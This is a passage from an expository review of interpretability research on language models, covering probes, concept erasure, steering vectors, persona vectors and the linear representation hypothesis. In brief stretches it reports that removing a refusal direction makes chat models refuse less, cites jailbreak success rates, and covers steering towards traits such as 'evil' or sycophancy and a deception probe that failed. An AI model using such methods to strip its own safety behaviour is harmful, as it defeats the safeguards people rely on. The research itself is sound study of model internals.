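If a disc is coded as +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the turn as +1 for black and −1 for white, then the disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 meaning black and −1 meaning white. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of these two numbers always has the same sign as their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is why it succeeded. The linear colour probe could still separate empty squares from occupied ones.

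Encoding ownership is useful because the rules are the same for both players, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour. A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher picked the wrong label, even when the model encodes a closely related property linearly.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg 2026, a different Garg from the one behind the "cat" and "happy" example) later supported this reading by calculating how well each label can be predicted from the input alone. Predictions based on who placed each disc, ignoring all flips, are 80% accurate for colour, above the linear probe's 74%, and 81% accurate for ownership, far below the linear probe's 99%. So the ownership probe must read the effect of flips, but a probe could reach 74% on colour without doing so.

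*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that changing the activations along the ownership directions also changes the model's moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards.

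### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the activations of Meta's Llama-2 models encode where real places are. They ran the names of thousands of places through the models, recorded the activation at the last token of each name and fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude. In the 70-billion-parameter model, R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts, was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 within New York City. The same method predicted the death years of historical figures, the release dates of artworks and the publication dates of news headlines with R² between about 0.75 and 0.89.

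The main objection is that a probe can learn a map from its training labels even if the model doesn't have one. Suppose a model has one direction for each country and no information about where countries are. The probe can give each direction the average coordinates of its country. It would then place Lyon and Marseille at the same point in central France, but its R² would still be high because most of the variation in world coordinates is between countries.

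Gurnee and Tegmark tested a probe for latitude and longitude on countries left out of its training data. The fit got worse, but the probe still tended to put these countries in roughly the right position relative to others. This is some evidence that the model encodes where countries are relative to one another, and that the probe has to learn how to convert this into latitude and longitude.

Names also give away locations. Garg predicted coordinates from nothing but the short sequences of letters in each name and reached an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. To allow for this, Garg measures how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

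share of gap closed = (probe score − text-only score) ÷ (1 − text-only score)

For world places, this is (0.91 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or 77%. The figure ranges from 63% to 77% across the two datasets and the sizes of Llama-2, so the activations contain much more than the spelling. For New York City, the text-only score is 0.33, partly because many names include a borough or a number. The published scores are 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest, so they are not evidence that the models contain a map of the city.

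Even a probe that predicted the coordinates perfectly would show only that they can be read from the activations. To show that the model uses them as a map, a researcher would have to change the coordinates in the activations and find that the model's answers about distances or directions change to match.

### Truth without labels

A probe for truth usually needs statements that people have marked as true or false. This is a problem if the aim is to learn what a model knows beyond what people can check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which uses no such labels. It turns each question into a pair of texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". After removing the average difference between the "yes" and "no" activations, it trains a linear probe that gives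 each text a probability p of being true. The loss for each pair has two parts:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first part of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, because if "yes" is right, "no" must be wrong. A probe could meet this condition by always outputting 0.5, so the second part penalises that. The loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

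Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a cat. If the probe gives x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 when there is a cat, and the reverse when there isn't, its probabilities always add up to 1 and it is always confident, so its loss is zero. In practice, what CCS learns depends on which properties stand out in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt, CCS often learned to tell the words apart, and when they added a fictional character's opinion, it often learned the opinion.

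Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, also objected that other properties, such as being widely believed, can satisfy the same consistency conditions and agree with truth on most examples. They found that probes trained on ordinary statements, including those trained with labels, failed to generalise to negated ones. Together, these results mean that a low CCS loss is not evidence that the probe has found what the model represents as true, so researchers need an independent way to check.

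### Truth directions across topics and negation

Marks and Tegmark used labels. They trained a probe on one subject and tested it on another, on the assumption that truth is one of the few things the subjects have in common. Garg compared their published scores with those of a classifier given only the text. When trained and tested on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the text-only classifier reached 97–99%, so a high probe score on those statements is weak evidence that the probe detects truth. When Garg trained the classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on translations between Spanish and English, its score fell to 49%, or chance level, while the probes reached 97% on the same test.

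Transfer is much less reliable when training data contain no negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, traced the problem to two directions. Along one, true statements differ from false ones in the same way whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, the difference reverses with negation. A two-dimensional example shows the effect:

| Statement | True | False |
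|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| With "not" | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A difference-in-means probe trained only on statements without "not" points along (1, 1). Its dot product with every negated statement is zero, so it can't tell true negated statements from false ones. If the second direction had a stronger effect than the first, the probe would label true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on both kinds of statement cancels the second coordinate and leaves (1, 0), which separates true from false for both kinds. Consistent with this, Garg reports that probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities reached 96–99% accuracy on negated translations, where the text-only classifier was again at chance.

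These results concern short, clear-cut factual statements and don't show whether probes can detect when a model is being dishonest. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested a probe built on the two-direction idea and trained on deceptive answers. Its AUROC averaged only 0.48 across four other kinds of lie.

### Hierarchies of concepts

The properties discussed so far are single labels or quantities, but many concepts also form hierarchies. Osaka, for example, is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested whether linear methods can recover such hierarchies from Llama 3 and Qwen3 models.

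For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they approximated the model's computation with a linear map from the activation of the child, "Osaka", to that of the parent, "Japan". They ran the map backwards to find a direction for each parent in the layer that holds the child. To classify a new place, they took the dot product of its activation with each parent's direction and chose the parent with the largest result. They used a separate map for each level of the hierarchy and each subject. For places, they trained the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, using only facts that the model answered correctly.

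The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how often the model switched to a new parent when they subtracted the old parent's direction and added the new parent's.

| Subject | Linear map (%) | Ordinary linear classifier (%) | Successful switches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68 | 55 | 67 |
| Research topics | 52 | 36 | 35 |
| People | 89 | 63 | 65 |
| Organisations | 93 | 72 | 57 |
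| Organisms | 72 | 55 | 57 |

The directions for each subject occupied a different part of the activation space, but their arrangement was similar across subjects. Each part had roughly 150–250 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues conclude that all four models they tested encode hierarchies linearly.

But the readings don't always form a consistent hierarchy. For example, the maps placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. Because each level has a separate map, nothing forces the levels to agree, and good accuracy at each level doesn't show that the model stores one connected tree. Switching parents also had mixed success. It worked for 65% of places in Llama 3.1 8B on the examples that all four models knew, but for only 12% of organisms in Qwen3 14B, even though the maps identified the right parent for 80% of those organisms.

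## Removing and adding directions to test for cause

To test whether a model relies on a property that a probe can read, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes to match. They can delete the property, replace its value with one from another text, or add a vector that represents it.

### Deleting what a probe can read

The simplest way to delete a property is to train a probe and remove its direction. If w is the probe vector scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes h − (w · h)w, and the probe then gives every text the same score. But a second probe may still detect the property along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, therefore keeps training a new probe on what is left and removing its direction, until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

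INLP can remove much more than the target property. In the toy model with "cat" and "happy", suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1, and that half the texts are about cats and half are happy, independently. The probe vector for "cat" is (1, −0.75). Removing that direction leaves one number per text, its position along (0.6, 0.8), which equals 0.6 × cat + happy. A second probe can still detect cats from this number with 75% accuracy, so INLP removes that direction too. This leaves nothing of the activation, so the information about "happy" is also lost.

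In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. They removed one property at a time from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, accuracy was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
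|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt performance, although six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

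The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. The evidence for parts of speech is better. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct tags as an extra input and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered to at least 92%, so the loss came mostly from the missing tags. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to only 74%.

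In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before they removed anything. Removing information about phrase starts lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. The random controls for these two tests gave 57.5% and 57.3%. So phrase boundaries may matter slightly when BERT predicts a hidden word. BERT could also use them in earlier layers, which this experiment did not change.

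### Erasure with a guarantee

*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", introduced a method that removes a property in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. The method relies on a theorem: no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same mean activation. This holds for any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. The proof uses the fact that replacing every activation with its class mean never raises a linear probe's average loss. If the class means are all equal, this replacement makes the activations identical, so the probe can only make a constant guess.

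Many edits would make the means equal. The one with the smallest average squared change is:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

The terms work as follows, from right to left:

- x − μ is the activation minus the mean of all activations.
- W whitens the result, which means that it rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. It is the inverse square root of their covariance matrix.
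- P keeps only the part of the whitened activation that varies with the labels. It projects onto the columns of WΣ, where Σ holds the covariance of each coordinate with each label.
- W⁺ reverses the whitening.

The formula then subtracts this part from x. For a property with two classes, P keeps at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. In that case, LEACE reads the property with a probe vector and subtracts along the difference-in-means vector.

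In the toy model, LEACE computes an activation's "cat" value as its dot product with (1, −0.75), then subtracts a multiple of (1, 0). The text about a moderately happy cat has the activation (1.3, 0.4). Its "cat" value is 1 and the average is 0.5, so LEACE subtracts 0.5 × (1, 0) and gets (0.8, 0.4). Every text now has a "cat" value of 0.5, and this text's "happy" value is still 0.5, whereas INLP would have destroyed the information about both.

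The guarantee covers average loss but not every way of scoring a probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that some linear scores can still have an AUROC above 0.5. Suppose a probe gives three texts of one class the scores 2, −1 and −1, and gives every text of the other class 0. Both classes have a mean of zero, but a text from the second class outranks one from the first two-thirds of the time. A nonlinear probe may also find the property, and so may the model's later layers, which are also nonlinear. *LEACE* therefore includes concept scrubbing, which applies the eraser at every layer in turn.

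Erasure doesn't solve the problem of correlated labels. In the earlier example with 100 texts, the model encoded "happy" but not "cat", and most of the cat texts were happy. Using LEACE to erase "cat" would remove "happy" completely. If the model's output then got worse, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had been using "cat".

### Swapping values between two texts

A researcher can also replace a property's value with the one it has in another text, rather than deleting the property. The model processes a base text, and a source text supplies the new value. Suppose the base text mentions a cat and the source text doesn't. If the model uses "cat" from a certain part of the activation, replacing that part with the corresponding part from the source text should produce the output the model would give if the base text had no cat but were otherwise the same.

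Distributed alignment search looks for the part that behaves like this. Lee and colleagues write the swap as:

new activation = Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h(base) + ΠR h(source)]

R rotates the activation space, Π keeps a few of the rotated coordinates, I − Π keeps the rest, and Rᵀ rotates everything back. The researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap, and training adjusts R so that the outputs after swapping match the predicted outputs as often as possible. Researchers have also done swaps using directions from the Jacobian lens, a newer method for reading activations as words.

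Because training picks the subspace that changes the output most effectively, it can find one that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 how this happens. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (a, b). The first is 1 for texts about cats and 0 for others, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output but is always 0 in normal texts. Whether a text is about cats therefore never affects the output. Swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, with (0, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, gives (0.5, 0.5). The swap has moved half of the difference in a into b, so the output changes. A probe along the diagonal would also detect cats, so both tests would wrongly suggest that the model normally uses this direction.

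Canby and colleagues (2025) questioned how reliable such interventions are in general. They judged methods by completeness, meaning how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, meaning how little it changes other properties. They found a trade-off between the two. INLP in the toy model is an extreme case, since it removes "cat" completely but also removes "happy".

Some features may not lie in a flat subspace, so a researcher might replace the rotation R with a nonlinear map, but a successful swap is then evidence about the model only if the researcher limits the map in advance. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They also found near-perfect matches for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A flexible enough map can do the computation itself,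 much as a large MLP probe can memorise random tags.

### Steering with a vector

The formula for steering is:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The vector can come from any method that finds directions, and researchers developed several in 2023 and 2024:

- Contrastive activation addition takes the difference in means between two sets of answers to the same questions, such as answers that agree with the user and answers that don't.
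- Inference-time intervention changes the output of selected attention heads, choosing those from which a probe can best tell true from false.
- Representation engineering, proposed by Zou and colleagues in 2023, covers both reading and controlling high-level concepts such as honesty. Its main method takes differences between pairs of activations and uses the direction along which they vary most.

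Other work takes vectors from sparse autoencoders, as Anthropic did when it made Claude 3 Sonnet keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Some newer methods move the activation along a curve instead of a straight line.

How well a steering vector works also depends on the text and token positions it comes from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed in three models and varied only the activations used to build the vector, which changed the success rate substantially. The best vectors came from positions where the model was about to produce the behaviour. Whether the behaviour had already appeared in the text mattered less.

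### Refusal, personas and the Assistant axis

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that one direction in the residual stream largely controls whether chat models refuse a request. Removing it made the models refuse less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the effect of adding a vector depends on its length, while the effect of removing it depends only on the line it lies on. The removal result suggests that refusal depends on something along that line, and the addition result shows that a large enough push along it causes refusal.

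In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied a similar approach to character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They called the resulting directions persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to make one. The researcher writes prompts that bring out the trait and others that suppress it, and the model responds to both. A second model scores the responses from 0 to 100, and the researcher keeps only those that are coherent and show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, averaged over all tokens in each response.

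Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated this for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points during the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. The "evil" vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the "humorous" one was barely effective even at the end. Vectors may form earlier than this, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text.

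Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished chat model, even though the cosine similarity between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a much larger set of characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, they combined five instructions to play the role with 240 questions, then averaged the activations over the responses that were in character. The main direction along which the roles differed was similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and roles such as bard and ghost were at the other. The models' default persona, the helpful Assistant, was near the evaluator end.

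Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the role vectors. When they steered models away from the Assistant, the models took on other identities more readily. For example, they told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from. It normally named the company that developed it, but when steered it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that ask them to play a harmful character. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time.

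Models also move along this axis without any intervention. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the Assistant when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away when discussing emotional problems or the nature of AI. Models that were further from the Assistant in one turn were more likely to answer a harmful request in the next, with a correlation of 0.39–0.52.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

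h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. If τ is 2 and an activation has a value of 1.5, capping adds 0.5 × v. If the value is 3, nothing changes. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same kinds of tests.

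### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering for changing a model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. The comparison used 500 concepts and the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

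The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any of them is low. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 gets zero. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept using a separate set of instructions.

| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns edits to activations) | 0.741 |
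| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained for both detection and steering) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| Main method of representation engineering | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues also found that linear probes and difference in means detected concepts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942, but difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. This fits the toy model, where adding a probe vector also disturbed the other feature.

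Later work has improved on some of these scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled the directions of sparse autoencoders with tags people had given to online forum posts, and picked the directions that matched best. For several forums, the selected directions steered about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting is a hard baseline because chat models are trained to follow instructions.

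Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found one reason why steering with a fixed vector works less well than prompting. A prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while a fixed vector is applied with the same strength at every token. They trained a method called PSR to imitate prompting by setting the steering strength separately for each token, and it compared well with prompting on AxBench.

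A single overall score can hide large differences between broad and detailed targets. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored methods from 0 to 4 on targets at three levels of detail. For example, a broad target might be to express autonomy, and its most detailed version might require the phrase "self-authored". On broad personality targets in Gemma-2-9B, difference in means scored 3.10 and prompting scored 2.99. On the most detailed ones, difference in means scored 0.05 and prompting scored 3.17. A vector can apparently push a model towards a general manner but not make it use a particular phrase.

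*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the side effects of 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models from AxBench, using tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, safety and text quality. No steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also having worse side effects on average. The table gives some of the results for the smaller model, with all three measures on a scale from 0 to 2.

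| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss in relevance to the instruction | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| PSR, applied at all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The side effects were often worse when the instructions were in a language not used to build the vectors. For difference in means, the loss in fluency rose from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in four other languages, while the gain in concept score stayed the same. Steering does have the practical advantage that its strength can be adjusted continuously. These comparisons cover only models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how steering would compare with prompting in today's largest models.

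### Variation between inputs and the effect of strength

Average scores also hide large differences between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B. The vector's effect varied widely, and for a significant share of inputs it pushed the model in the wrong direction. This was partly because the models preferred certain answers, such as "A" over "B", whatever the question. The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, which suggests that how well steering works depends more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model.

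Raising the strength doesn't solve this. In AxBench, stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. At the earlier layers, the concept also became less evident beyond a certain strength. Very strong steering can stop a model from producing sensible text. Lu and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose when pushed far from the Assistant. In another experiment, a strong push towards a "pacifist" persona made Qwen repeat the same few words. These failures probably occur because a large push produces activations unlike any that the later layers received in training.

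### Why successful steering doesn't identify the model's own direction

Making a model less sycophantic by adding a vector doesn't prove that the model normally encodes sycophancy along that vector. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) show why in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. They measured how strongly the model preferred the agreeing answer, then steered it with a vector built from about 2,000 questions on sycophancy. For comparison, they steered it with three vectors from Lu and colleagues' role library (skeptic, devil's advocate and judge), none of which was designed to target sycophancy.

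On average, the role vectors had 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Yet they were almost at right angles to it, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. Very different directions can therefore produce much the same change, perhaps by affecting the same later computation.

In Qwen, even random vectors of the same length reduced sycophancy on average, although the effect varied widely between vectors. The role vectors' effects were only 1.0–1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, so some of their apparent success may come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. In Gemma, random vectors had hardly any effect.

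The example of the unused coordinate also shows this, because b affects the output but is always 0 in normal texts. Adding (0, 1) to the activation would steer the model reliably, although no normal text changes the output this way. Steering shows what the later layers do with an activation that contains the vector, but not whether the model produces such activations by itself.

A stronger case also needs evidence from unsteered activations. The Assistant axis has some, because a model's natural position along it predicts harmful answers and capping only raises values that have fallen below a normal level. But this doesn't single out the exact direction, since capping along another direction that overlaps with it might work just as well.

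## The linear representation hypothesis and its versions

Linear probes and most steering methods assume that a feature corresponds to a direction. The idea goes back to word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported a regular pattern in the word vectors of a language model:

queen − king ≈ woman − man

The same step seemed to turn any male word into its female counterpart, which suggested a way to solve analogies by arithmetic. To complete "man is to woman as king is to ...", a program computes woman − man + king and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

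How well this works depends on the analogies. GloVe word vectors scored much lower on BATS, a test introduced by Gladkova and colleagues in 2016, than on a smaller test.

In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* stated as a general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The name "linear representation hypothesis" then spread. Lee and colleagues found five papers that had used it by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, but the name doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

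### Strong and weak readings

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished the strong reading of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from the weak reading, that some are.

A single clear counterexample refutes the strong version, and researchers have found several, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Smith at first called this version "much more speculative" than the weak one, but wrote in a later review of the essay that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith also objected in the review that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. This objection applies to versions that also assume each feature has a single meaning that people can interpret. That assumption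 is separate from linearity, since a model could encode everything linearly in features that nobody understands.

The weak version claims only that some features are represented linearly. Lee and colleagues point out that no counterexample can refute it, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question isn't one of those. It also gives no basis for predictions about the next feature or the next model.

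### Subspace, measurement and intervention

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a mathematical form. They studied the model's last step, where the final activation λ(x) of a text x meets the unembedding matrix. Each token y has its own vector γ(y) in that matrix, and the probability of y as the next token is:

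P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Park and colleagues treat a concept as something that can change while the rest of the output stays the same, such as gender or language. Pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", define it. They found three meanings of "linear representation" in earlier work:

- Subspace: the difference γ("queen") − γ("king") points the same way as γ("woman") − γ("man") and the differences for all other such pairs.
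- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from the activation.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

The subspace form leads directly to the measurement form. When two probabilities from the same softmax are divided, everything cancels except:

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

If all the gender pairs share a direction, γ(W), that direction is a probe vector for gender. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained gender probe could partly detect French, but γ(W) would not pick up this correlation.

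Intervention needs another vector, λ(W), which satisfies two conditions:

λ(W) · γ(W) > 0 and λ(W) · γ(Z) = 0

Here Z is any concept that can vary independently of W. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. For example, gender is causally separable from the choice between English and French, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The two conditions also hold in the toy model with "cat" and "happy". The representation vector of "cat", (1, 0), has a dot product of 1 with its own probe vector, (1, −0.75), and 0 with the probe vector of "happy", (0, 1.25). So γ(W) corresponds to a probe vector and λ(W) to a representation vector.

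### The causal inner product

Researchers often compare concept directions by cosine similarity, but training doesn't determine the angles between them. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The dot products between γ(y) and λ(x) stay the same, and so do the model's predictions, but the angles between concept directions can change.

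Parallel differences stay parallel under this change, so it can't turn a linear concept into a nonlinear one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a related theorem from 2024. Under the theorem's conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

To get meaningful angles, Park and colleagues require causally separable concepts to be at right angles. They replace the dot product with a causal inner product, which puts a matrix between the two vectors:

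⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, counting every token in the vocabulary once. The derivation assumes that knowing the value of one concept for a randomly chosen word gives little information about a concept separable from it. For example, knowing that a word is French shouldn't help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1.

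The same matrix turns a direction for reading a concept into one for changing it:

λ(W) = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ(W)

In the toy model, the matrix with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64) turns the probe vector of "cat", (1, −0.75), into its representation vector, (1, 0), and the probe vector of "happy", (0, 1.25), into (0.6, 0.8). The ordinary cosine similarity between the two probe vectors is −0.6, which makes the concepts look opposed, but their similarity is 0 under the inner product defined by this matrix.

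Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, with 4 to 63 word pairs for each. They compared each pair's difference with the average direction of the concept's other pairs. For 26 concepts, the pair differences matched this average much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". The French-to-Spanish direction, built only from word pairs, also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones.

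The steering experiment used texts such as "Long live the", for which the model's top prediction was "king". Adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the top prediction and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. The vector didn't affect capitalisation, since the odds of "King" against "king" stayed the same.

Most of the separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. This result is less informative than it looks, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues add that whitening, the rescaling the causal inner product relies on, can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

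The objection doesn't affect the steering results or the agreement between word pairs, which Park and colleagues compared with random pairs. It also doesn't explain why the directions for related concepts, such as different verb endings, were not at right angles to each other.

A more practical limit is that the method needs pairs of single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness doesn't correspond to any particular pair of tokens, and that one pair can differ in several concepts at once. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park and colleagues later extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal,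 and estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. Golechha and colleagues make the same objection to the geometry in that paper.

### Why linear representations might arise

A transformer's design doesn't require it to encode features as directions, but *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that training encourages this. In the paper's simplified model of language, a text determines the values of some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next token reveals them all. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is about royalty but leaves gender open.

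Suppose the odds of a female word against a male one are the same in every text that leaves gender open. The dot product of λ(x) with γ("queen") − γ("king") must then equal its dot product with γ("woman") − γ("man") for all these texts. The two difference vectors can therefore differ only in directions that don't affect predictions for these texts. The assumption holds if concepts are independent, but it is a strong one for real language.

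Jiang and colleagues' other argument relies on gradient descent, the standard training method, and doesn't need equal odds. When a text does settle the gender, the wrong word should have a probability close to zero, which the softmax function approaches only as the dot products grow without limit. This part of training works like fitting a classifier, and gradient descent is known to push such a classifier towards the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every word pair, so the differences between the paired words' vectors become parallel. If the activations are also trained, from a suitable starting point, their differences turn towards this direction too.

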